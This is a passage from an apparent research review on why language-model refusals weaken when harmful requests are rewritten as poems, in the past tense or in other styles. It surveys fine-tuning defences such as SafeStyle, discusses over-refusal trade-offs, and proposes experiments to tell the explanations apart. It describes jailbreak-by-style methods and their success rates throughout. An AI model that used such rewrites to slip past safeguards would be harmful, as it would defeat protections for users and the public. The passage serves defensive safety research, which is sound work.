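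No one appears to have published a test of harmfulness and refusal directions on poems. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained probes on attention weights, which can't replace a measurement of either direction. They propose, as future work, finding a direction that represents a "poetic processing mode" and weakening it to see whether harmful poems become less effective. Finding such a direction would be easy, since models distinguish verse from prose almost perfectly. If weakening it brought back refusals, researchers would still have to check whether the harm signal had risen or the pull toward answering had fallen.

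The evidence on verse is indirect so far, and the two closest comparisons give different results. Changing the grammar of a request seems to leave the harm signal intact, while semantic rewriting seems to weaken it. Rewriting a request as a poem usually changes both its grammar and its vocabulary. If the change in vocabulary is what weakens the signal, harmful poems that keep their explicit terms should still produce a strong signal, while those that rely on metaphor should not.

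## What fine-tuning and data-mixture experiments show

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing what a model learns from. In *fine-tuning*, they train a finished model a little further on examples they choose. If the model fails to refuse harmful requests in some style because its safety training included no refusals of requests in that style, adding some should fix the failure. If it fails because it learned to associate the style with harmless requests, adding more harmless examples in that style should make the failure worse.

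### Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse in the past tense

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to repair this by training a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They reworded 50 of their 100 harmful requests to make 394 training examples, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also added ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything, varying the number to get different mixtures. As before, they counted an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts at a request drew a harmful answer.

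| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that the model had not seen in training, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden topics. The 74% appears to cover all 100 requests rather than only the 50 test requests, because another judge gave the untuned model 47%, and 47% of 50 is not a whole number. The fall is so large that this uncertainty hardly matters.

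Every mixture contained the same number of refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations. The ASR was zero with 7,500 conversations and 24% with 19,300. The assistant does what the user asks in nearly all such conversations, so the difference fits competing objectives about as well as it fits distribution shift. The longer training may also have partly overwritten the refusals.

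Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. With 5% refusals in the mixture, the model declined 22 of them, so part of the improvement came from a general reluctance to answer. The 2% mixture is more informative because the ASR fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three points, a difference that could be chance. But the harmless requests were not in the past tense, so a model that had learned to refuse any question about how people once did something alarming, such as besieging a castle, would get the same scores.

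The single refusal line may have made over-refusal worse. Kim and Kim, who found that stock refusals make models rely on superficial cues, also tried 15 differently worded refusals, each followed by the same explanation as before. The models then answered more of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, but still fewer than models trained on the explanations alone. Varying the line would probably have reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's over-refusal somewhat.

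The paper cites this one experiment as evidence for both mismatched generalization and distribution shift. Both explanations predict the repair, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. It also cannot separate rarity from association, because adding refused past-tense requests makes such requests less rare and also weakens any association between the past tense and harmlessness.

### Familiar phrases in OLMo's training data

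The rarity and association explanations make opposite predictions about a style that is common in training but appears mostly in harmless text. To look for such styles, Xiao and colleagues split each style phrase in their harmful requests into pairs of adjacent words and counted how often those pairs occurred in the OLMo models' public instruction-tuning data. Pairs from phrases that had raised the ASR were significantly more frequent, on average, than pairs from phrases where the attack had failed.

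The phrases that weakened refusals were therefore common in the tuning data, which is some evidence against the rarity version. But the count does not separate harmless examples from harmful ones, so it does not directly measure whether these phrases are associated with harmlessness. Frequent word pairs are also typical of clear instructions, which models may comply with more often whatever the training data contains.

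A form may not have to be very common to have an effect. Shaib and colleagues cut OLMo's refusals with a stock phrase taken from a grammatical pattern that occurs only 54 times in the set of reasoning exercises.

### Tuning on harmless lists and poems

A better test is to create the association and observe the effect. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions, none of them about lists or poems, and had GPT-4o reduce each to its subject. They then added a phrase before or after it asking for a list or a poem. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that touched on safety. The resulting training sets covered the same subjects in different styles. Another set kept the original varied phrasing, and one had no style phrases.

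They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each styled set, with style-free examples making up none, half or all of the data. They then tested the resulting models on 2,134 harmful requests, each in all six forms, and ran everything three times.

Xiao and colleagues report five main results:

- Every kind of harmless tuning raised the ASR, as earlier work had also found.
- The ASR rose most sharply when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training examples.
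- Replacing styled examples with style-free ones removed much of this extra rise.
- It made little difference whether the style phrase came first or last.
- Tuning on lists did the most damage overall, including to refusals in other styles, and tuning on the varied originals did the least.

The sharp rise for matching styles also appeared when they tuned the model on requests for news stories or legal documents.

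This is the best evidence for association over rarity. The tuning only added harmless requests for poems. It removed no refusals from the model's earlier training data, so harmful requests for poems were no rarer there than before. Rarity could still explain the result if further training easily overwrites refusals where a model has seen few of them, but then tuning on lists should have damaged refusals of poem requests about as much as tuning on poems did.

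After tuning on list requests, the ASR also rose considerably for harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, so the effect did not depend on exact wording. The ASR rose much less when the tuning phrase and the phrase in the harmful request shared an opening word but only one asked for a list. In OLMo, by contrast, the exact words of the stock phrase seemed to matter more than its grammar. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the task a phrase sets, because Shaib and colleagues' substitute phrases kept the grammar but changed the task.

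That possibility also limits the conclusion. A model tuned on a thousand poems may have learned that requests for poems are harmless, which would weaken its harm signal. Or it may have become more inclined to start writing a poem when asked, which would strengthen the pull toward the task without changing the harm signal. The tuned models got better at harmless requests in the matching style and generally worse at those in other styles, so they had certainly learned the task. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how either the harm signal or the pull toward the task changed.

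The experiment also created the association in a model that had already finished its safety training, using data in which every example could be in one style. It shows that such an association is enough to weaken refusals. It does not show whether commercial models acquired one for verse in their original training, particularly since its instructions were plain-prose requests for a poem rather than poems themselves.

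### Fifty refusals in a matching style

To prevent the damage, Xiao and colleagues developed SafeStyle, which adds a few harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data, with the requests written in the same style as the rest. They tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in one style plus 50 safety examples, either in their original varied phrasing or in the matching style. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from before to after tuning, for harmful requests in that style.

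| Training and test style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matching safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The comparison between the last two columns is much better controlled than the past-tense experiment, because the number of refusals is the same and only the style of the refused requests differs. If the safety examples had just made the model more cautious in general, both kinds should have worked about equally well, but for poems they differed by 18 points. The order for poems was the same in the other two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-12B, with increases of 8.0 and 19.4 points after ordinary safety examples and decreases of 5.2 and 0.6 after matching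 ones. Two other judge models gave similar results for Llama.

For lists, however, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as matching ones in Llama. Matching the style also added little when the researchers tuned the model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 real instructions in many styles. The ASR rose by 41.6 points without safety examples, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary ones and 4.5 with matching ones. Matching seems to matter most when nearly all the tuning data is in one unusual style.

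In the Bayesian version of the association account, the 50 examples wouldn't have to offset the 10,000 completely. Fifty harmful requests among 10,000 harmless ones put the odds of harm for that style at 1 to 200. A model that learned those odds would still refuse any request whose content favored harm by more than 200 to 1, and most of the requests in these benchmarks are openly harmful.

The result for Shakespearean English is especially useful because Llama already gave many harmful answers to requests for that style before the tuning. Fifty matching refusals cut the rate of harmful answers by 34 points in Llama and by 50.5 points in Qwen2.5-3B. The missing refusals were therefore easy to teach, as they had been for the past tense.

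Xiao and colleagues also compared the models' answers to harmless requests with GPT-4o's. After tuning on poems, the rate at which Llama's answers to harmless poem requests were preferred rose by 16.6 points with matching safety examples and by 16.8 points without any safety examples. A model that had begun refusing poem requests in general would have lost many of these comparisons. However, the experiment tested only everyday requests, not harmless requests for poems about dangerous subjects, where over-refusal would appear first.

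### Whether the repair carries over to other styles

Xiao and colleagues describe SafeStyle as robust even on styles the model did not see in training. They tuned Llama on news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in attack success rate over six styles. With matching safety examples, the average fell by 1.6 points after the news tuning and 1.5 after the legal tuning.

But the six styles include legal documents, the style the model was trained on, where the ASR fell by 8.2 and 8.6 points. Either drop by itself lowers the six-style average by about 1.4 points, which leaves hardly any improvement for the other five styles. Those styles had plenty of room to improve, since training on refusals in Shakespearean English alone could lower that style's ASR by 34 points. If refusing harmful requests for legal documents had taught the model to recognize harm in any style, some of those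 34 points should have shown up in the average.

The matching examples did keep tuning from weakening safety in the other styles. Tuning on legal documents without safety examples raised the average ASR across the six styles by 56 points. Adding 50 legal-style refusals prevented this, and so did adding 50 ordinary safety examples. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary examples lowered the ASR in the other five styles by two or three points, slightly more than the matching ones did.

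This last comparison assumes that the figures for single styles and the averages come from the same runs, which may not be true. If they do, tuning on news stories without any safety examples made Llama about five points safer in the other five styles, which is hard to believe because tuning on harmless data otherwise did damage. The cautious conclusion is that training on refusals in one style prevented damage in the others but did not make the model noticeably safer there than it already was.

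### Models tuned to write like drunk people

In September 2026, Markovic reported in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* that models taught to write like drunk people became easier to jailbreak. The underlying paper, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), describes a more complicated case than style simply weakening refusals. The researchers fine-tuned several older models on about 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about being drunk and a site for regretted text messages, then gave the models 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

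As a control, they tuned three of the models on ordinary dialogue with typing errors added.

| Model | ASR after drunk messages | ASR after sober dialogue with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 85% |

Shetty and colleagues conclude from the differences that surface style alone does not explain the harmful answers, but the figures also give little support to a special role for drunkenness. Sober text produced most of the effect in the two Llama models and a larger effect than drunk text in Mistral. With 100 requests, gaps of 11 to 13 points could be due to chance. The controls also did not include the same dialogue without typos, so it is unclear whether the typos mattered or whether tuning on any casual text would have done the same.

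The study does rule out toxic messages as the explanation for the high ASR. Removing the about 11,000 messages that were abusive or otherwise toxic left the ASR roughly as high, at 58%, 60% and 81%. This agrees with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that harmless tuning data can weaken refusals in general. The study does not isolate the effect of style, and it provides little evidence about stylistic rewrites, because the researchers changed how the models write and did not reword the harmful requests.

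### What a cure by data can prove

Adding refusals in a style to the training data can repair refusals in that style even if their absence didn't cause the problem. In the earlier worked example of competing objectives, a rewrite raised the pull toward the task to 3, level with the harm signal, and the model refused only half the time. Training on refusals in that style might then raise the harm signal to 6. The model would refuse 95% of the requests even though the pull that caused the failure was unchanged.

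Xiao and colleagues also tested a defense that uses no refusals in the matching style and instead limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few words of an answer. After tuning on poems, it kept the increase in ASR below one point in all three models, though Llama's harmless poems improved less than with SafeStyle. This defense teaches a model nothing new about harm in poems, so it can only have preserved refusals that the model already had. The result also suggests that tuning weakened safety largely by changing how answers begin, which fits a stronger habit of starting on the task at least as well as it fits a weaker harm signal.

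Even when training on refusals in a style fixes the problem, the model may have learned any of several things, each with different consequences for requests outside the training data.

| What the model learned | Harmful requests in a new style | Harmless requests in the trained style | Harmless plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse harm in the trained style | Little change | Still answered | Still answered |
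| To refuse harm in any style | More refusals | Still answered | Still answered |
| To refuse more in general | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |
| To refuse the trained style itself | Little change | More refusals | Still answered |

In the past-tense study, only the mixture with 2% refusals left harmless plain requests nearly unaffected. That mixture could have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, harmful requests in any style, or any request in the past tense. Nobody tested harmful requests in another style or harmless questions about the past, so the results don't show which it learned. The mixtures with more refusals clearly taught it to refuse more in general, whatever else they taught it.

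SafeStyle comes closest to teaching a model to refuse harmful requests only in the trained style. Refusals hardly improved in other styles, and the model still answered harmless requests in the trained style well. These results could mean that the model learned to recognize harm in that style, or that it learned to act on harm it already recognized. Distinguishing the two requires measurements inside the model before and after fine-tuning.

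### Learning to refuse the wrapping

Some safety training does teach models to refuse prompts because of their form. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on jailbreak prompts, mostly long role-playing scenarios, paired with safe answers from the models themselves. They then tested the models on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a random half of the usable jailbreaks. The two left columns come from the same benchmark.

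| Training data | ASR | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes, 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Harmless plain prompts only, same amount as the mixture | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |

After training on jailbreaks alone, the model refused over three quarters of the harmless look-alikes. It had become more cautious in general, but refusals rose more for the look-alikes (56 points) than for plain prompts (31 points). Judged by ASR alone, the training would have looked almost completely successful.

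Adding harmless look-alikes removed most of the over-refusal but also lost about half of the safety gain. On this benchmark, the model trained on the mixture refused no more look-alikes than the control trained on plain harmless prompts, yet its ASR was well below the control's. Some of the improvement therefore came from distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The results were worse on a second set of look-alikes, where the model refused 40% after the mixture and 24% after the control, and in the smaller model, which still refused more than half of the look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues did not study verse, but training a model to refuse harmful poems without including harmless ones risks the same over-refusal.

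*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that this over-refusal arises because harmful training examples also contain harmless wording, which the model can learn to treat as a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* isolated this wording by deleting only the explicitly harmful words from the examples. When the models refused a harmless request, their internal states were closer to those produced by the leftover wording than when they answered one. In a harmful poem, nearly all the leftover wording is verse, so a model could learn to treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

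The usual precaution is to train on harmful and harmless requests in both plain and rewritten form. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this with plain and jailbreak-like prompts, and included the harmless jailbreak-like ones specifically to limit over-refusal. In such a training set, the form of a request is a much weaker cue for whether to refuse.

The harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), 65% of the answers in these examples ended by hoping the reply had helped. A model trained on the full training set ended 20% of its safe answers to jailbreaks that way, while a model trained on only its safety examples never did. The paper also shows three pairs of harmful and harmless questions with the same kind of fictional frame or stated purpose, and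 the tuned model handled both questions in each pair correctly. But the researchers chose those pairs by hand from cases the model had got right, so they show that a model can ignore the frame and judge the content, but not how often it does.

Training can reach the same goal through different internal changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to treat a harmful request the same way whether it was plain or inside a jailbreak. They used requests that the model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak. One method trained the model to give the jailbreak version the same reply it had given the plain request. The other trained the model's internal states for the jailbreak version to match those for the plain request, over the words that both prompts shared at the end. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching the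 replies left an average attack success rate of 5.7%, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Matching the internal states left an attack success rate of 38.1%, but the model answered 88.3% of those harmless requests.

Irpan and colleagues found that training a model to match its replies to two versions of a prompt moved its internal states for those versions further apart, even as the replies became more alike. The states should have moved closer together if matching the replies worked by making the model process a jailbreak as it processes a plain request. They measured this in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and in a parallel experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, so it may not hold for jailbreaks. But it is a clear case of training that corrected a model's behavior without restoring the internal state that had produced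 the correct behavior before. Training could likewise teach a model to refuse harmful poems again while it still processes them quite differently from the same requests in prose.

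## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Training a model to refuse harmful poems would probably restore its refusals of harmful requests written in verse, whichever of the four explanations is right. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change something that would have a different effect under each one, and the explanations differ less than their names suggest.

### Where the explanations conflict

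Distribution shift is an explanation about the training data, and competing objectives is one about what training rewards. Mismatched generalization is about a difference between two things a trained model has learned, and attention dilution is about what happens inside the model when it reads a particular prompt. Wei and colleagues traced competing objectives and mismatched generalization to "the level of data and training", which doesn't specify what computation goes wrong.

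Any two of the explanations can be true of the same model. If a lack of verse in refusal training caused attention heads to give too little weight to the harmful words in poems the model could otherwise understand, distribution shift, attention dilution and mismatched generalization would all be correct. If the model also had a habit of starting straight away on whatever a poem asks for, competing objectives would be correct too. None of these would be the single real cause, because each would describe a different part of how the failure happened.

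The explanations conflict when each is treated as the main cause. They make different predictions about the strength of the harm signal in verse, the effect of adding harmless poems to the training data, and whether restoring attention would bring refusals back. They also make different predictions about strengthening refusals in prose, which should help in verse too if the model recognizes the harm there but is pulled more strongly toward answering than refusing, but should help little if refusals don't carry over from prose to verse.

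Measuring the harm signal may not be enough to separate the explanations, although it looks like the most direct test. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reproduced both of Wei and colleagues' failures in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input named operations to perform on a string of symbols, and the models learned to answer unsafe combinations with a special null symbol. To produce mismatched generalization, they referred to operations by names that the safety data left out, although it included the same operations under other names. To produce competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe elements in one input.

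Successful attacks of both kinds produced internal states close to those for safe inputs. The resemblance depended more on how often an attack succeeded than on which failure it exploited. One type of competing-objectives input, which succeeded 97.2% of the time, produced states much like those for safe inputs. The states for another type, which succeeded 31.5% of the time, were less similar.

This is a reason for caution more than a refutation, because the competing-objectives inputs were partly safe and some of the resemblance may have been accurate. The researchers also averaged the states over positions that included the model's output, which would make a successful attack look safe whatever its cause. A better test would use entirely harmful requests and measure the states before the reply begins.

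The size of a drop in the harm signal also predicts behavior poorly. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most, "distractors" and "poems", did not have the highest attack success rates. "Poems" here probably means prompts that ask for harmless poems along with the answer, as in one of Wei and colleagues' tests, rather than requests written in verse.

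### The prompts

The experiment could start with the 1,200 harmful requests from the poetry studies, each paired with a matched harmless request, as in the roleplay study by Chowdhury and colleagues. Every request, harmful or harmless, would appear in six versions.

| Version | Style | Vocabulary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Prose | Explicit | Short |
| Plain, mild | Prose | Mild | Short |
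| Padded | Prose | Explicit | As long as the poem |
| Padded, mild | Prose | Mild | As long as the poem |
| Explicit poem | Verse | Explicit | Long |
| Mild poem | Verse | Mild | Long |

Comparing the mild poem with the padded, mild prose shows the effect of verse while holding length and vocabulary fixed. Comparing padded prose with plain prose shows the effect of length.

Testing vocabulary in both prose and verse matters because the effects of vocabulary and verse may not be additive. Chowdhury and colleagues found that one part of a roleplay prompt could have little effect by itself but a large effect when combined with other parts. Mild words might likewise have little effect in a short prose request but a large one in a poem.

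The experimenters also need to split the requests into two sets before looking at any results. They would use one, the development set, to choose layers, attention heads and the strength of any edit, and would report results only from the other.

### The training arms

Five copies of one open-weight model would each get 10,000 further training examples. In every copy, 9,800 of these would be the same ordinary conversations in prose. The other 200 would differ:

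- **Reference:** harmless prose requests with helpful answers.
- **Harmless poems:** the same harmless requests in verse, with the same answers.
- **Refusals in verse:** harmful requests in verse, with refusals.
- **Refusals in other styles:** the same harmful requests written as, for example, letters or news stories, with the same refusals.
- **Plain refusals:** the same harmful requests in prose, with the same refusals.

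The harmless-poem arm differs from the reference arm only in style, and the three refusal arms differ from one another only in style. The reference arm is necessary because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

The best precedent is the SafeStyle experiment by Xiao and colleagues, although its requests asked for answers in a style and weren't written in verse themselves. Fifty refusals were enough to change the models in that experiment a lot, but 200 harmless poems might have no measurable effect. A second round with 1,000 special examples in each arm would guard against concluding that a prediction had failed when there were just too few examples.

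### What to measure

The study needs five measures for each version of a request:

- **Refusal:** whether the answer is a refusal, a harmful answer or neither.
- **Comprehension:** whether the model, in a separate conversation, can restate in prose what the request asks for.
- **Harm judgment:** whether the model, in another conversation, says that fulfilling the request could hurt someone.
- **Attention:** how much weight the harmful words get at the end of the prompt, in the heads that affect refusals of plain requests.
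- **Internal contrast:** how far the model's internal states separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, computed separately for prose and verse.

The harm judgment is biased because asking about harm prompts the model to look for it, which the model may not do when answering a poem. A correct judgment therefore shows that the model can recognize the harm, but not that it recognized it when answering the poem.

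The internal contrast depends heavily on where researchers measure it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in the late layers. A measurement at layer 12 could hardly distinguish a model that had failed to detect the harm from one that had detected it and was about to answer anyway. Researchers should therefore choose the layers in advance and measure the contrast twice, at the end of the request and just before the reply.

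### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the predicted change in the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful poems relative to the reference arm. The last column shows the measurement that should accompany the failure in verse.

| Explanation | Harmless poems | Refusals in verse | Refusals in other styles | Plain refusals | Accompanying measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift (rarity) | Little change | Large fall | Some fall, if the styles resemble verse | Little change | Poems lie far from the refusal examples |
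| Distribution shift (association) | Rise | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Weaker harm signal in verse |
| Mismatched generalization | Rise only if comprehension improves | Large fall | Fall as refusals cover more styles | Little change | Good comprehension, few refusals |
| Competing objectives | Rise | Fall | Fall | Fall | Harm signal as strong as in prose |
| Attention dilution | Little change | Fall | Fall if those styles also add distracting text | Little change | Less attention to harmful words |

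Every explanation predicts that training on refusals in verse will lower the ASR, so this arm serves only as a positive control. If the ASR doesn't fall, the training was too weak to test anything else.

The most informative arms are the harmless poems and the plain refusals. If harmful requests in verse succeed more often after training on harmless poems, that would count against rarity but would fit both association and competing objectives. In that case, a large fall in their success rate after training on plain refusals would favor competing objectives, because association would not explain why refusals in prose affect verse.

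Rarity and mismatched generalization make nearly the same predictions for any model that reads verse well, so separating them requires models that differ in how well they read verse. The padded prompts test attention dilution by length better than any training arm does.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the experiment gave the following results. They are invented, but the reference rates are close to those Sorokoletova and colleagues reported for Qwen3-14B.

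| Training arm | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 47% |
| Plain refusals | 4% | 37% |

A *difference in differences* compares the change in one group with the change in another. In percentage points it is

$$(37-47)-(4-10)=-4.$$

The ASR fell by 10 points in verse and 6 in prose, so the plain refusals seem to have helped even more in verse than in prose. In log-odds, the result points the other way:

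$$\left[\log\frac{0.37}{0.63}-\log\frac{0.47}{0.53}\right]-\left[\log\frac{0.04}{0.96}-\log\frac{0.10}{0.90}\right]\approx -0.41+0.98=0.57.$$

The log-odds of a harmful answer fell by 0.98 in prose but only 0.41 in verse, so about 42% of the effect carried over.

Log-odds are the better scale for this test because the competing-objectives explanation gives a definite prediction on that scale. In its simplified formula, the log-odds of refusal equal the harm signal minus the task pull. If plain refusals strengthen the response to harm equally wherever the model recognizes it, the log-odds of attack success should fall by 0.98 in verse too, lowering the ASR there to 25%. If the model doesn't recognize the harm in verse at all, the ASR should stay at 47%. A result of 37% lies between the two and would be consistent with the model recognizing the harm in some poems but not in others.

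The results for harmless poems could change this conclusion. Suppose refusals of harmless poems rose from 5% to 7% after the same training. That is only two percentage points, but it is a rise of 0.36 in log-odds, nearly as large as the 0.41 for harmful poems. Most of the increase in refusals of harmful poems could then come from a greater tendency to refuse any poem.

### How many prompts and training runs

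To tell an ASR of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$ with separate groups of prompts, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. For 47% and 37%, this gives

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.249+0.233)}{0.01}\approx 380.$$

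Giving every arm the same requests reduces the number of requests needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing such data by taking the difference in scores on each question. If 14% of the poems went from a harmful answer to a safe one and 4% went the other way, about 135 poems would be enough to detect the same 10-point fall.

The difference in differences is an interaction, so estimating it takes a larger sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced design, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times the sample if it is as large as the main effect, and sixteen times if it is half as large. In the worked comparison, detecting the difference of 0.57 in log-odds would take about 1,100 requests in each of the four cells, without the gain from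 pairing. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the cell with an ASR of 4%, which would have only 44 harmful answers, so a model that refuses plain requests less reliably would be easier to study.

Several predictions in the table are of little or no change, and confirming these takes large samples. A nonsignificant result from 380 poems per arm would still be compatible with a change of about 7 points. Showing that the ASR changed by less than 5 points would take about 1,700 poems per arm if the arms used separate poems. The researchers should fix that margin beforehand, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for its own equivalence tests. That paper also checks its method for false positives by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

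Adding more wordings of each request does not replace adding more requests, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse another. Testing 380 requests in five wordings each therefore does not give 1,900 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

Testing more prompts can't make up for too few training runs, because two copies of a model trained on identical data in a different order can differ in how often they refuse. If the ASR varied between such runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs per arm would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points on the difference between two arms. Ten runs per arm would narrow it to about ±4. Xiao and colleagues used three runs, which might therefore be too few to detect a 10-point difference.

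### A version with a harmless topic

Companies train their models on data that outsiders mostly can't see or change. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train small models from scratch to refuse something harmless. They would then know what each model had learned from, and could build in a cause of the failure and check whether they can detect it with their measurements.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless refusals for a different purpose. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models to refuse math questions, and both then refused about 95% of them. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from refusal, without having to judge how dangerous an answer was.

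They also showed why the experiment needs a comprehension measure. They had a language model reword math problems to involve unusual but harmless things such as unicorns and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95% of the original problems but only 52% of the reworded ones. Either the new vocabulary made the problems harder or the rewording garbled them, and both could happen when a language model turns a request into verse.

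In the new experiment, the models could learn facts about invented people, such as their jobs and birthplaces. They would learn to answer questions about jobs and refuse questions about birthplaces. The researchers would write the facts and questions in twelve styles and separately vary whether pretraining and refusal training each cover one, four or twelve of them. Refusal training would never cover a style missing from pretraining, which leaves six combinations. All models would see the same total number of examples and learn to answer questions in the plain style only.

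Mismatched generalization predicts that the model will give correct birthplaces in styles that pretraining covers but safety training doesn't, and confused replies in styles that neither covers. Distribution shift predicts weaker refusals in both cases, but not what kind of reply will replace them. Comparing the replies would therefore separate two explanations that are hard to distinguish in the larger experiment.

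The most interesting models would be those trained on the same four styles in both stages. If narrower safety training is the whole reason for the mismatch, ability and refusals should carry over about equally well from these four styles to the other eight. If refusals still carry over less well, something about refusing must make it harder to generalize.

Existing results are mixed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on the training tasks, but generalizing to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that a model trained to stay within the limits of its authorization also did so with new wordings and scenarios, while still doing useful work. Neither study involved refusing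 a request because of its topic, so the equal-coverage models could plausibly generalize well or poorly.

The researchers could also build in the other causes. They could add many answered job questions in one style to associate that style with permitted questions. They could drill the model on birthplace questions in one style before refusal training begins, to strengthen the pull toward answering. They could add filler to the prompts to dilute attention. A second team, not told which cause was in which model, would then try to identify it using the five measures. If that team failed, the same measures would be little use for diagnosing a commercial chatbot.

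Jain and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they left some names for operations out of their safety data. They built in a gap between the two kinds of training, whereas this experiment would vary the size of that gap.

### A precedent from July 2026

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) has already trained tiny models to refuse one harmless task and keep doing another. The models were two-layer transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, inferring which one from examples in the prompt. Half of the models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. The others started on data that was 90% one task and moved gradually to an even mixture.

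The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models with balanced pretraining also refused the other task much more often, especially early in fine-tuning. To find out why, they switched off the second layer's attention in the models before any refusal training. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to about 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks depended on it. In the models with the changing mixture, accuracy fell to 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other. Refusal training then built on whatever parts the model already used, so refusals spread when the two tasks shared those parts.

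Only 22 of the 100 balanced models learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of the others, so the comparison uses a selected group of balanced models. The study also varied the order of tasks, not the range of styles, so it doesn't test any explanation of why verse weakens refusals.

It does show that the order of training can affect how refusals generalize even when the final mixture is the same, so an experiment on style coverage would have to keep the order fixed. It also suggests that refusals learned in prose may not reach verse if a model processes the two in largely separate parts. That kind of separation reduced over-refusal in these models, but it could be a weakness when the second task is the first one in another style. This is an extrapolation from copying symbols, and Bruijns and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how far their results extend to larger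 models.

### Limits of the design

The same doubt applies to the birthplace experiment. A small model may rely on single words where a frontier model uses the whole request, and twelve styles made from templates are much simpler and less varied than human writing. Larger models may also generalize refusals in ways that no small model does. The small experiment can show that a cause can produce the effect and whether the measurements detect that cause, but not how much the cause contributes to the 35-point gap in the poetry study.

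Internal edits, such as restoring attention or strengthening a harm signal, change more than the intended behavior. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models along directions for dozens of behaviors and scored the answers on 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, while random directions changed almost nothing. The most common pattern was a shift between longer, more detailed answers and terse ones. An edit that only made a model terser could lower the ASR, because short answers contain less harmful detail. A researcher might mistake this for restored recognition of harm.

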